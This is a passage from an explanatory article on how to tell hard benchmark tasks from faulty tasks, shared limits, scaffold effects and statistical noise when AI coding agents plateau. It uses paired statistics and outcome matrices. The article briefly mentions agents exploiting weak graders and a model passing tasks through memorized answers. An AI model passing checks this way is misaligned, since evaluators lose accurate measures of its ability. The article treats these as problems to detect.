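# Shared performance ceilings in agent benchmarks: how to tell task difficulty from the effects of scaffold, model and benchmark faults

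## What an agent's score measures and why different systems can stop at the same level

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through software tools. It can open files, run programs, search the web or query a database, then read the result and choose its next step. Developers and independent evaluators measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a way to check whether the agent solved it. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent solves. Companies use these scores to decide which models to release or buy, and policymakers use them to judge how fast AI is advancing.

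On some benchmarks, the leading agents reach nearly the same score despite using different models and surrounding software, and for some time none scores higher. This level is a shared ceiling. The remaining tasks may be too hard for current AI, but the same pattern can also come from errors in the tasks, a time limit that applies to every agent, or a test with too few tasks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures on that widely used benchmark came from the models or from the dataset.

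### From task statement to verdict

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Each began as an issue, a bug report or request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, and has a known human fix. One task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code referred to a variable before giving it a value.

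A run on this task starts in a container, an isolated computing environment, which holds the SymPy code as it stood before the fix. The agent receives the text of the issue and can read and edit the code. In a typical run it searches for the definition of `kernS`, reproduces the crash, edits a few lines, tries the input again and submits a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed; here they include a check that `kernS` returns the right expression for the reported input. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the human fix, and they catch damage to unrelated functions. The patch must pass every test in both groups, so a patch that stops the crash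 but breaks one other function scores zero, as an empty patch would.

The verdict is therefore reliable only to the extent that the tests match the request. They match closely in the SymPy task. OpenAI's reviewers gave both the issue and the test the best rating, since the test uses the exact input that the user reported. The match was poor in a task from the original SWE-bench, the larger set from which OpenAI selected the 500. A user had noticed that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting named `copy`. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with an exact wording, which the developers had settled in a discussion that the agent could not read, so an agent could respond sensibly to the issue and still fail.

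Several components contribute to a verdict. The model is the language model that reads the task and decides what to do. The scaffold is the software around the model, which *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) defines as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a model carry out agent tasks. Small differences between scaffolds matter. The SWE-Agent scaffold, for instance, has a file viewer that shows the model 100 lines at a time (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). A system is one model in one scaffold, and a leaderboard entry scores a system. The evaluation harness is separate software that sets up the tasks, runs the systems and grades the results. Its grader issues the verdict, using hidden tests in SWE-bench and a stored answer or a second language model in other benchmarks. The budget is how much a system may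 use on a task, in time, steps, money, attempts or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

Terminology varies, and "harness" causes the most confusion. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, meaning the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the "agent harness", or scaffold, from the evaluation harness.

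An agent's score measures the model and scaffold together, under particular test conditions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that changing the scaffold while keeping the same model can move the score by as much as 28 points on GAIA, a set of questions that combine web search with reasoning. The tasks can also differ between evaluations that use the same benchmark name. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the research organisation Epoch AI runs only the 484 it has validated on its own infrastructure (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). The 16 omitted tasks make up 3.2 percent of the benchmark, which is enough to matter when leading entries are a point or two apart.

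Four other benchmarks recur in research on agent scores. SWE-bench Pro has the same design as SWE-bench Verified but longer tasks, 731 of which are public. In CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce the results of a published research paper using the paper's code and data. Terminal-Bench consists of technical jobs such as building the Linux kernel from source. In tau-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop, and a second language model plays the customer.

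### Plateau and maximum

A plateau is the level at which the leading systems score now, while a maximum is the highest score any system could reach honestly, by working from the information in the task without having seen the answers or exploiting a weak grader. If the grader rejects correct work on F of N tasks, the maximum is (N − F)/N.

Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that 5 to 10 percent of SWE-bench Verified was invalid. If none of those tasks can be passed honestly, the maximum honest score is 90 to 95 percent, or 450 to 475 of the 500 tasks. A system that plateaus at 80 percent has passed 400 tasks, which would leave 50 to 75 solvable tasks. OpenAI's later audit found more faulty tasks, which lowers the maximum and leaves fewer solvable tasks.

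An agent's score can exceed the highest score it could reach honestly. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks checked for a parameter that the issue did not explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning showed that its information about the parameter came from the project's release notes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3 percent. Systems can still pass some broken tasks because some have lax tests that accept incomplete fixes, and a system may meet the requirements of an overly strict test through guessing or memorization.

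Leaderboard data alone rarely distinguish a plateau from a maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark stagnated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated when their scores also approach the benchmark's ceiling. Its saturation index divides the gap between the first and fifth scores by the standard error of that gap to obtain R, then computes exp(−R²). A value near 1 means that the gap is small relative to its standard error. The paper uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, which is practical but puts the leader at the ceiling by definition.

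The index measures how close together the systems' scores are and barely depends on how high they are. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and the first and fifth systems score 80 and 79 percent. With Akhtar and colleagues' default setting, which replaces the number of tasks with its square root so that very large benchmarks do not dominate, the index is 0.993. If both scores were 40 points lower, it would be 0.995. Akhtar and colleagues warn that clustering at a low level does not mean that models have solved the task.

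### Five explanations of a shared ceiling

The remaining tasks may be clear and fairly graded but too hard for present systems. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require calls to external software. Accuracy fell from 39 percent on tasks that need a chain of one or two tools to 13 percent on tasks that need five or more, as one would expect from real difficulty.

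Faulty tasks or graders also cause every system to fail the same tasks. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of the top five leaderboard entries solved. They inspected 40 and, by a deliberately strict standard, judged 14 invalid. The other 26 looked like fair tasks that nobody had yet solved.

Sometimes a condition common to all runs stops them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a CORE-Bench run in which Claude Opus 4.6 computed the correct value, but the 2,700-second limit expired before the harness collected the answer. Timeouts accounted for 17 of the 56 failures the paper classified, though in 14 of those 17 the agent had spent its time on repeated unsuccessful repairs. Limits can also come from outside the benchmark. In a newsletter post on running evaluations, Epoch AI reported that some model hosts cut answers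 off at a lower token limit than they advertise. An evaluator who ran every model through such a host would impose the same hidden ceiling on all of them.

Models may also share a weakness, because their developers train them on similar data by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Pairs agreed substantially more often when the models were more accurate, came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. That result comes from multiple-choice questions and may not hold for long agent runs. If it does, shared errors should be most common at the top of a leaderboard, where shared ceilings appear.

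Finally, the benchmark may be too small to show real differences between systems. For a system that solves a proportion p of n tasks, the standard error of the score is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80 percent on 500 tasks this is 1.8 points, and two systems treated as independent samples would have to differ by about 5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, has 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues report 95 percent confidence intervals on it of 86.8 to 99.5 for a score of 97.4 percent and 76.4 to 95.9 for a score of 89.7 percent.

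| Explanation | Which tasks systems fail | Effect of a new scaffold or model | Effect of a larger budget | What an inspection of failed tasks finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining tasks are hard | Mostly the same ones, and they are longer or more complex than the rest | Stronger systems gain gradually, on the easier of the remaining tasks first | Some gain, with diminishing returns | Clear tasks, fair graders, real mistakes by the agent |
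| Tasks or graders are faulty | The same ones, with little relation to difficulty | Almost none, unless a model has seen the answers or guesses the hidden requirement | Almost none, apart from lucky guesses | Correct work that the grader rejected, or requirements missing from the task |
| A common condition limits all runs | Those that need most of the restricted resource | Little while the condition stays in place; economical systems gain | Scores rise together if the budget is the limit; no change if the limit lies elsewhere | Valid tasks, with runs that stop midway or meet the same environment error |
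| The models share a weakness | Those that need one particular skill | None between similar models; a sudden gain from a different kind of model or a tool that supplies the skill | Little, since the same mistake recurs | Valid tasks that people can solve, with the same error from several models |
| The benchmark is too small | Partly different ones for each system, with changes between repeat runs | Real gains occur but stay within the noise | The same | No common pattern |

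The first two rows are hard to tell apart until someone inspects the failures. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more often broken than too hard. Such a result is a reason to inspect the task, but it does not prove the task is broken, because a shared limit or a shared weakness would also produce zero successes.

Systems with equal scores can fail different tasks. Nadgir and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, and it solved 32 of 39 tasks (82.1 percent) in both. The outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so the model must have solved six tasks in each scaffold that it failed in the other, and 38 across the two. Several explanations for a shared score can also be true at once, because a benchmark can contain both faulty tasks and hard ones and also have a tight time limit.

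### Factors held constant

Varying one factor clears only that factor, and only over the range that the experiment covered. Anything held constant remains a possible cause.

Suppose that an evaluator runs five models in four scaffolds and all twenty systems stop near 80 percent. The tasks may be responsible, but the systems also shared a grader, budget and containers, and the five models may have learned from much the same data. The result is therefore consistent with every row of the table. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that among 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, pairs that shared a model agreed on 85 to 93 percent of tasks, whatever their scaffolds. This is good evidence that the choice among those scaffolds had little effect on most outcomes, but it doesn't explain why the agents failed particular tasks, since all of them faced the same tests.

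The *DynamicMCPBench* experiment shows how a test condition shared by every model can be mistaken for task difficulty. Every model failed the same 31 percent of tasks, and Kamiński and colleagues concluded from the pattern across models that difficulty belongs to the tasks and not to any one system. Scores ranged from 7 to 51 percent, so the models did not share a ceiling, but attributing a shared ceiling to task difficulty relies on the same inference. All 24 models worked against recorded tool responses instead of live ones. A call with no recorded counterpart returned an error, so a model that took a valid but new route failed. Longer tasks offer more chances to leave the recorded route, which may explain some of the drop in success on those tasks.

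The reference solutions had faults too. When Kamiński and colleagues rechecked each task against the recorded run they had built it from, 104 of the 750 were inconsistent, and these were 4.3 times more likely than the others to be solved by no model. Removing them raised every model's score by about six points and left the ranking unchanged. Comparing models could not have exposed the problem, because the faulty tasks lowered all their scores by a similar amount.

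Changing several factors at once makes it hard to separate their effects. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the stored answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results which no agent could reproduce exactly. After repairs and a move to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95 percent, so 42 percent was not its limit. But because the repairs and the new scaffold were introduced together, we can't tell from the two scores how much of the 53-point gain came from each.

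## Comparing the systems task by task

Two systems with the same score may have solved the same tasks or different ones, so the easiest check on a shared ceiling is to compare their results task by task. This requires only the outcome matrix, a table of passes and failures with one row per system and one column per task. The SWE-bench maintainers publish these results for their leaderboard entries, so anyone can do the comparison without running a model.

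*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analyses the results published as of 30 July 2026. Its 134 SWE-bench Verified entries were submitted between 2023 and 2025, so they show the plateau near 80 percent but not the higher scores that came later. The top two entries each solve 396 of the 500 tasks, or 79.2 percent.

### The two-by-two table

For any two systems A and B, every task falls into one of four groups. For the two leaders the counts are:

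| | B solves the task | B fails the task |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves the task** | a = 378 | b = 18 |
| **A fails the task** | c = 18 | d = 86 |

The difference between the two scores is (b − c)/n, where b is the number of tasks that only the first system solves, c is the number that only the second solves, and n is the total number of tasks. The 464 tasks on which the leaders agree add equally to both scores, so only the b + c discordant tasks affect the difference.

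To find the uncertainty in the difference, give each task the value +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B solves it, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these values is the difference between the scores, and their variance is (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)². Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the two leaders, the standard error of the difference is √36/500, or 1.2 points, which gives a 95 percent interval (±1.96 standard errors) of −2.4 to +2.4 points. Treating the two entries as independent samples would have given a standard error of 2.6 points. The paired standard error is smaller because both systems were run on the same tasks and mostly had the same outcomes.

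McNemar's test asks whether the discordant tasks lean towards one system by more than chance would explain. If the systems are equally good, each discordant task is as likely to fall to A as to B, like a fair coin toss. With m = b + c discordant tasks, the exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting min(b, c) or fewer heads in m tosses, capped at 1:

p = 2 × Σ C(m, k) / 2^m, summed over k from 0 to min(b, c)

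With 36 discordant tasks, an 18 to 18 split gives p = 1. The p-value falls below 0.05 only when the split reaches 25 to 11, a gap of 14 tasks or 2.8 points.

Many software packages use a chi-square approximation instead of the exact sum, and the two can disagree close to the significance threshold. Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes a pair of models on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, for which the approximation gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. At a threshold of 0.05, the difference is significant only under the approximation. Agent benchmarks are often small enough for the choice to matter, and the exact test takes no extra work.

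### Testing for equality

A benchmark with too few discordant tasks can give a large p-value even when one system is better than the other. For example, Nadgir and colleagues found a tie on CORE-Bench v1.1 between Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent and in OpenCode. Of the 39 tasks, 12 were discordant, six in each direction, so McNemar's test again gives p = 1. But the standard error of the difference is √12/39, or 8.9 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from −17 to +17 points. The data are therefore consistent with either scaffold being much better than the other on tasks of this kind.

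Showing that two systems perform equally well requires an equivalence test, with a margin chosen beforehand. The margin is the largest difference that would not matter for the purpose at hand. The evaluator then tests two claims, that system A is better by at least the margin and that system B is better by at least the margin. If both are rejected at the 5 percent level, the systems are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference, which extends 1.645 standard errors each way, lies inside the margin.

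The 90 percent interval for the SWE-bench leaders is ±2.0 points, so the two are equivalent if the margin is 3 points. If the margin is 1 point, the interval is too wide to show whether they are equivalent, even though their scores are exactly tied. For Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench the interval is ±14.6 points, so the evaluator could claim equivalence only by declaring in advance that a 15-point difference was unimportant. Liu and colleagues set no margin and so do not claim that the leading entries are equal.

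These intervals treat the tasks as a sample from a larger pool of similar tasks. They don't include the variation between repeat runs of the same system, which is another source of error.

### Overlap between failures

Two systems with the same score may fail mostly the same tasks or mostly different ones. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified each fail 104 tasks, and 86 of those are the same. If each had failed 104 of the 500 tasks at random, they would have shared about 22 (104 × 104/500). On CORE-Bench, the two scaffolds each fail seven tasks and share one, close to the 1.3 expected by chance (7 × 7/39).

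Cohen's kappa puts this comparison on a common scale. It corrects the rate of agreement for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because two systems with high scores will agree on many tasks by chance. Two unrelated systems that each solve 79.2 percent of tasks would both pass 62.7 percent and both fail 4.3 percent, so they would agree on 67 percent. The SWE-bench leaders agree on 92.8 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.78. The two CORE-Bench scaffolds agree on 69 percent of tasks, compared with 71 percent expected by chance, so their kappa is −0.04.

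| | Top two entries on SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds on CORE-Bench v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each system | 396 of 500 (79.2%) | 32 of 39 (82.1%) |
| Discordant tasks | 18 and 18 | 6 and 6 |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.2 points | 8.9 points |
| Smallest margin for equivalence | 2.0 points | 14.6 points |
| Shared failures, observed and by chance | 86 and 22 | 1 and 1.3 |
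| Kappa | 0.78 | −0.04 |
| Rough 95% interval for kappa | 0.71 to 0.85 | −0.5 to 0.45 |

Only the SWE-bench tie seems to come from the same set of obstacles stopping both systems. The equal totals on CORE-Bench appear to be a coincidence, since the systems failed mostly different tasks.

The CORE-Bench count is uncertain. Nadgir and colleagues give the number 12 in their text for this pair of scaffolds, but a chart caption in the same paper appears to use it for tasks whose outcome varied among the three scaffolds that ran Opus 4.5. Both cannot be right, because they also report that every task passed in at least one of the three. If the pair had disagreed on 12 tasks and shared one failure, 13 tasks would have varied. If the caption is right, the pair share at least two failures and disagree on at most ten tasks, and kappa is 0.13 or higher. That would weaken the case that the two scaffolds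 fail on different tasks, though every task that one scaffold failed was still passed by another.

The run logs show how the disagreements arose. One task was to measure how well a method predicts drug targets. In CORE-Agent, the model could not load a Java component, fell back on a simplified calculation and got the wrong value, while in OpenCode it worked through the version conflicts and ran the full code. On another task, about the sharing of political news, CORE-Agent succeeded by skipping packages that the result did not need. OpenCode compiled one of those packages and then ran out of time on a large dataset. We can't attribute the disagreements to scaffold design alone, because OpenCode had a limit of 45 minutes per task and CORE-Agent had five hours, and only the OpenCode run used the model's extended reasoning.

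Very close agreement between models can be a sign of a fault in the scaffold or the grader. In ComtradeBench, a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service, the models Kimi and Claude tied at 97.5. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. Two unrelated models, one with about ten times as many parameters as the other, received identical scores on every generated version of a task. The scaffold made all the decisions that mattered, such as when to retry a failed request, and the grader checked the form of the answer without comparing it with the correct records. After the researchers changed both, eight models that had been indistinguishable scored between zero and 0.974. Systems of different ability rarely agree on everything, so a perfect match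 across tasks is a reason to check the scaffold and the grader before the models.

### From two systems to a whole leaderboard

Liu and colleagues extend the idea of discordant tasks to any group of systems. They define the effective size of a comparison as the number of tasks that at least one system in the group solves and at least one fails. All other tasks add the same amount to every system's score.

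| Entries compared on SWE-bench Verified | Solved by all | Solved by none | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| All 134 | 0 to 2 | 30 to 32 | 468 |

The last row is derived from Liu and colleagues' report that outcomes varied across the 134 entries on 468 of the 500 tasks. Each of the other 32 tasks was either solved by every entry or failed by every entry. The weakest entry solved only two tasks, so at most two of the 32 were solved by every entry.

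A benchmark's effective size depends on which systems are being compared. 468 tasks are informative for the full leaderboard, but only 164 are for the top ten. The tasks that no longer separate the top ten are better than the others at separating strong from weak systems across the whole leaderboard. They distinguish the systems of 2023 from those of 2025, but the top ten either all solve or all fail each one. Part of the drop is also automatic, because a smaller group has fewer chances to disagree. Two unrelated systems that each score 79.2 percent would disagree on about 165 tasks, which is the baseline for judging the leaders' 36.

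Dropping the uninformative tasks does not help distinguish neighbouring entries. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty entries on only the 209 tasks that separate the top twenty, the gap between first and thirtieth grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. But McNemar's test separated no more neighbouring entries than before, because the dropped tasks had not affected its results in the first place.

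The exact test found no significant difference in any of the 29 adjacent pairs among the top thirty systems; the smallest p-value was 0.545. The median gap between neighbours was one task and the median number of discordant tasks was 61, so a typical split was about 31 to 30. With 61 discordant tasks, significance would require a split of at least 39 to 22.

This result doesn't prove a ceiling, because neighbours on a sorted list are the hardest pairs to separate, and thirty closely spaced systems can cover a wide range of ability. On SWE-bench Lite, a 299-task version, the top thirty spanned 21.1 points, and again none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. Among all 435 possible pairs in the Verified top thirty, 194 differed significantly, and 41 still did after correction for multiple comparisons. So the first-place entry is probably better than the thirtieth, even though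 the order of the leading few is unsettled. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

More tasks would help only if the new tasks lean towards one system. Suppose the benchmark grows k-fold while b and c keep their proportions. The gap reaches the 5 percent threshold when

k ≥ 1.96² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

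A pair with 54 discordant tasks and a gap of two needs 52 times as many tasks, about 26,000. That was also the typical requirement among the leading adjacent pairs, excluding ties. If the 54 discordant tasks split 32 to 22 instead, about 1,040 similar tasks would be enough. The formula has no solution for an exact tie. Kotawala gives a more extreme case from Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, where two models had 241 discordant items and a gap of one. The estimated requirement was about 2.4 million items, which he treats as a sign that the difference cannot be measured.

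### Nesting and what it leaves open

If the leading systems share a performance ceiling, the stronger of any two should solve almost every task that the weaker one solves. Liu and colleagues measure this with a nesting coefficient, the share of the weaker system's solved tasks that the stronger system also solves. A value of 1 means that the weaker system solves no task that the stronger one fails. Among the 16 entries that solve at least 370 tasks, the median is 0.935.

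They compare this with a baseline, the value expected if each system's successes fell on tasks at random, which equals the stronger system's score. The median baseline for the same group is 0.774. Nesting exceeds its baseline at every level of the leaderboard, and by more among weak entries (0.712 against 0.370) than among strong ones.

The baseline treats all tasks as equally hard, and no real benchmark is like that. When some tasks are easier than others, any two systems will tend to solve the easy ones, and their successes will nest even if the systems have nothing else in common. A formula makes the effect precise. Let θ be the probability that a system fails a given task, varying from task to task but the same for both systems, and let luck on each task be independent. The probability that both fail a task drawn at random is then the average of θ², which equals

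(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate of joint failure under the random baseline. The second comes entirely from differences in task difficulty, so it appears even if there is no flaw or habit that only these two systems share.

A simple probability model with invented numbers reproduces the SWE-bench tie almost exactly. It has 500 tasks, of which two equally able systems always solve 350, never solve 75, and independently solve each of the other 75 with a probability of 0.6. Each system then solves 395 tasks on average. Both solve 377, both fail 87, and each solves 18 that the other fails, compared with real counts of 378, 86, 18 and 18. The model gives a nesting of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.78.

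The model does not explain why the 75 tasks are out of reach. They could be too hard for both systems, or their graders could reject every correct answer, and the outcome matrix would be the same. High nesting therefore shows that systems share their successes and failures, but not whether difficulty or defects are the cause. Liu and colleagues use human estimates of how long the tasks take as separate evidence against defects. They also checked for contamination. If models had learned the answers in training, older tasks should be easier for them, but the correlation between a task's year and the top ten's success rate was only −0.07, with an interval that included zero. Liu and colleagues regard age as a weak proxy and do not rule out contamination.

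The two leaders may also resemble each other because they are nearly the same system. Only 61 of the 134 entries have a single usable model label, and the task-level comparison can be made without knowing which models the entries used. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold, so two entries built on the same model could agree closely even with different scaffolds. A tie between two versions of one model would be much weaker evidence about the tasks than a tie between models from different developers, so the evaluator should identify the models before interpreting the overlap.

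### Variation between repeat runs

One assumption of the small model is that luck decides some tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much luck affects scores. They tested three openly available models in two scaffolds, at two settings for output randomness, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points.

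Runs still varied with the randomness set to zero, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests alter the output. In one such case, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a task from Django, a web framework, produced the same first 93 tokens and then diverged. One run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

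The most useful figures for comparing systems task by task come from Devstral-2 in a simple scaffold called nano-agent. It solved 63.5 percent of the 500 tasks per run on average. Over five runs, it solved 76.2 percent at least once and 49.1 percent every time, so about 135 tasks had mixed results. For each of these tasks, the results differ in either four or six of the ten possible pairs of runs, so two runs of this same system would disagree on 54 to 81 tasks on average.

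The two SWE-bench leaders disagree on only 36 tasks, and neighbouring entries in the top thirty typically disagree on 61. The comparison with Devstral-2 is rough because it is weaker than the leaders and probably has more borderline tasks. Still, it shows that disagreements between single runs of two systems don't prove that the systems have different strengths. The Opus 4.5 comparison on CORE-Bench has the same limitation because it uses only one run in each scaffold.

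The remedy is to run every system at least twice, then subtract the disagreement between runs of the same system from the disagreement between runs of different systems. Only the remainder can come from differences between the systems.

Repeat runs also sharpen the comparison of total scores. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the difference worth detecting, the number of runs needed for each system is approximately

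n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

If a system's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an evaluator needs 9 runs per system for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 2-point difference at the 5 percent level, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs require 18,000 attempts per system. Leaderboards with one run per entry cannot support claims about a 1-point difference. More runs reduce the error from run-to-run variation but not the error from having only 500 tasks, so an evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the benchmark still needs the interval derived from the discordant tasks.

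A tie between best runs is even weaker evidence. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best runs. Qwen's results varied so much between runs that its best score was not reproducible.

### Tasks that at least one run has solved

If any system legitimately solves a task even once, the task is possible. An evaluator can identify these tasks by combining the legitimate successes from every recorded run of every system.

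On SWE-bench Verified, the top two entries together solve 414 of the 500 tasks and the top ten together solve 449, leaving 51 that none of the top ten solves. At most 32 tasks remain unsolved by any of the 134 entries, so lower-ranked entries have solved at least 19 of the 51, or over a third. The earlier table shows that entries ranked 11 to 20 solved ten of these, entries ranked 21 to 50 solved six more, and entries below fiftieth place solved the remaining three to five.

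Nadgir and colleagues report that on CORE-Bench v1.1, choosing the best scaffold for each task after the fact would give 100 percent for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 solved only 51.3 percent in its worst scaffold. Impossible tasks therefore cannot explain a ceiling on this benchmark. This is partly because the researchers had already used agents' logs to find and remove unsolvable tasks. The same result would be stronger evidence on a benchmark that had not been filtered in this way.

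Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, made a similar comparison on 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, using five leading open-source scaffolds that had all run GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 issues and the five together solved 184, but only 52 issues were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that the model could solve 37 issues that the best scaffold missed, and that a better scaffold could recover them.

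Luck could account for much of that gap. A system that solves a task with probability p will solve it at least once in k independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1, five runs give a 41 percent chance. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran an unchanged Devstral-2 five times, the share of tasks solved at least once was 12.7 points above the average run. In *ReCreate*, the share solved by at least one scaffold is 12.3 points above the best scaffold. The other four scaffolds solved between 102 and 119 issues, so the average of the five was about 39 percent, with 61 percent solved by at least one and 17 percent by all. Five runs of the model DeepSWE-preview in the scaffold R2E-Gym, also unchanged, averaged 34 percent, with 53 percent solved at least once and 15.5 percent every time. The scaffolds in *ReCreate* differ somewhat more than those repeat runs did, but without repeat runs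 of each scaffold, nobody can say how many of the 37 issues a better design would recover.

The union test remains valid when luck is involved, because a lucky but legitimate solution still proves that the task can be solved. But luck makes the union a less reliable guide to the score that one system could achieve. A system with a 10 percent chance on each of 50 tasks will solve about five of them in a run, however many it would solve across a hundred runs. It may therefore keep failing most of these tasks in each run for a long time, even though the union shows that they can be solved.

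Each success also has to be genuine. Weak tests can accept an incomplete fix, and a model can pass a faulty task because it has memorized details missing from the task, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.2. A rare success by a low-ranked entry on a task that every leader fails is especially suspect. Reading the passing patch takes a few minutes and shows whether the agent could have derived it from the issue and the code. If it could, the evaluator can rule out that the task is impossible.

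The test cannot show that a task is broken, because a task that no system has solved may just be too hard for current systems. The 30 to 32 tasks that every entry on SWE-bench Verified failed are the natural place to start an inspection, since the outcome matrix cannot show which of them are broken.

### Failing together and making the same mistake

An outcome matrix records which systems failed a task, but not whether they failed in the same way. One explanation of a shared ceiling is a weakness common to many models. If that explanation is right, the models should make the same mistakes on the tasks they all fail.

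*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* avoids the problem by using multiple-choice questions, which show which wrong answer each model chose. It counts agreement only where both models are wrong, so accurate models don't appear similar just because they are often right. The measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some may be more plausible than others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called CAPA. It also corrects for chance agreement, and it uses the probabilities each model assigns to the possible answers, so it can register that two models were nearly equally likely to make the same mistake.

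Agent benchmarks seldom offer a fixed list of wrong answers, so the evaluator has to compare what the agents submitted or which hidden tests each submission failed. In the drug-target task on CORE-Bench, the paper's code produces four values of the requested kind. GPT-5.4 reported the same wrong one in both CORE-Agent and Codex CLI, which suggests that the misreading comes from the model. Opus 4.5 failed the task in two scaffolds because software would not install. Both models succeeded in OpenCode. Their failures on this task overlap in the outcome matrix but had different causes.

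The most direct evidence on shared mistakes among coding agents comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). It repeats a 1986 experiment in which 27 human programmers independently wrote the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and made many of the same errors. Ron and colleagues used 23 models in five scaffolds and three programming languages to produce 69 programs. After an initial screening, which 48 programs passed, they ran those programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

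Changing the scaffold did little to reduce the overlap. Among pairs where both programs failed on some inputs, 87 of 158 pairs from different scaffolds (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same scaffold (65%). The expected count of 115 assumes that a program is equally likely to fail on any input. The nesting baseline has the same limitation, and the excess over the expected count does not by itself establish a shared weakness. Ron and colleagues wrote only one program per configuration, so they could not compare this overlap with the overlap between repeat attempts.

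They did, however, read the faulty programs. Most of the shared failures came from one error in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. For a long, flat triangle, the first circle is much larger. The specification was clear here, so the agents were at fault. Another group of failures came from a specification that allowed two ways of measuring an angle. These are mathematically equivalent but gave different verdicts on borderline cases under the program's rounding rule, and the reference program accepted only one of them. A benchmark would have recorded both groups as failures by several systems on the same inputs, even though the specification was at fault in the second.

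## Running every model in every scaffold

An outcome matrix shows whether systems fail the same tasks. But leaderboard entries often differ in both model and scaffold, so the matrix can't show which of the two matters. An evaluator can find out with a crossed design, an experiment that runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. If all the combinations stop at about the same score, no model or scaffold in the experiment raises the ceiling.

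### Setting up the experiment

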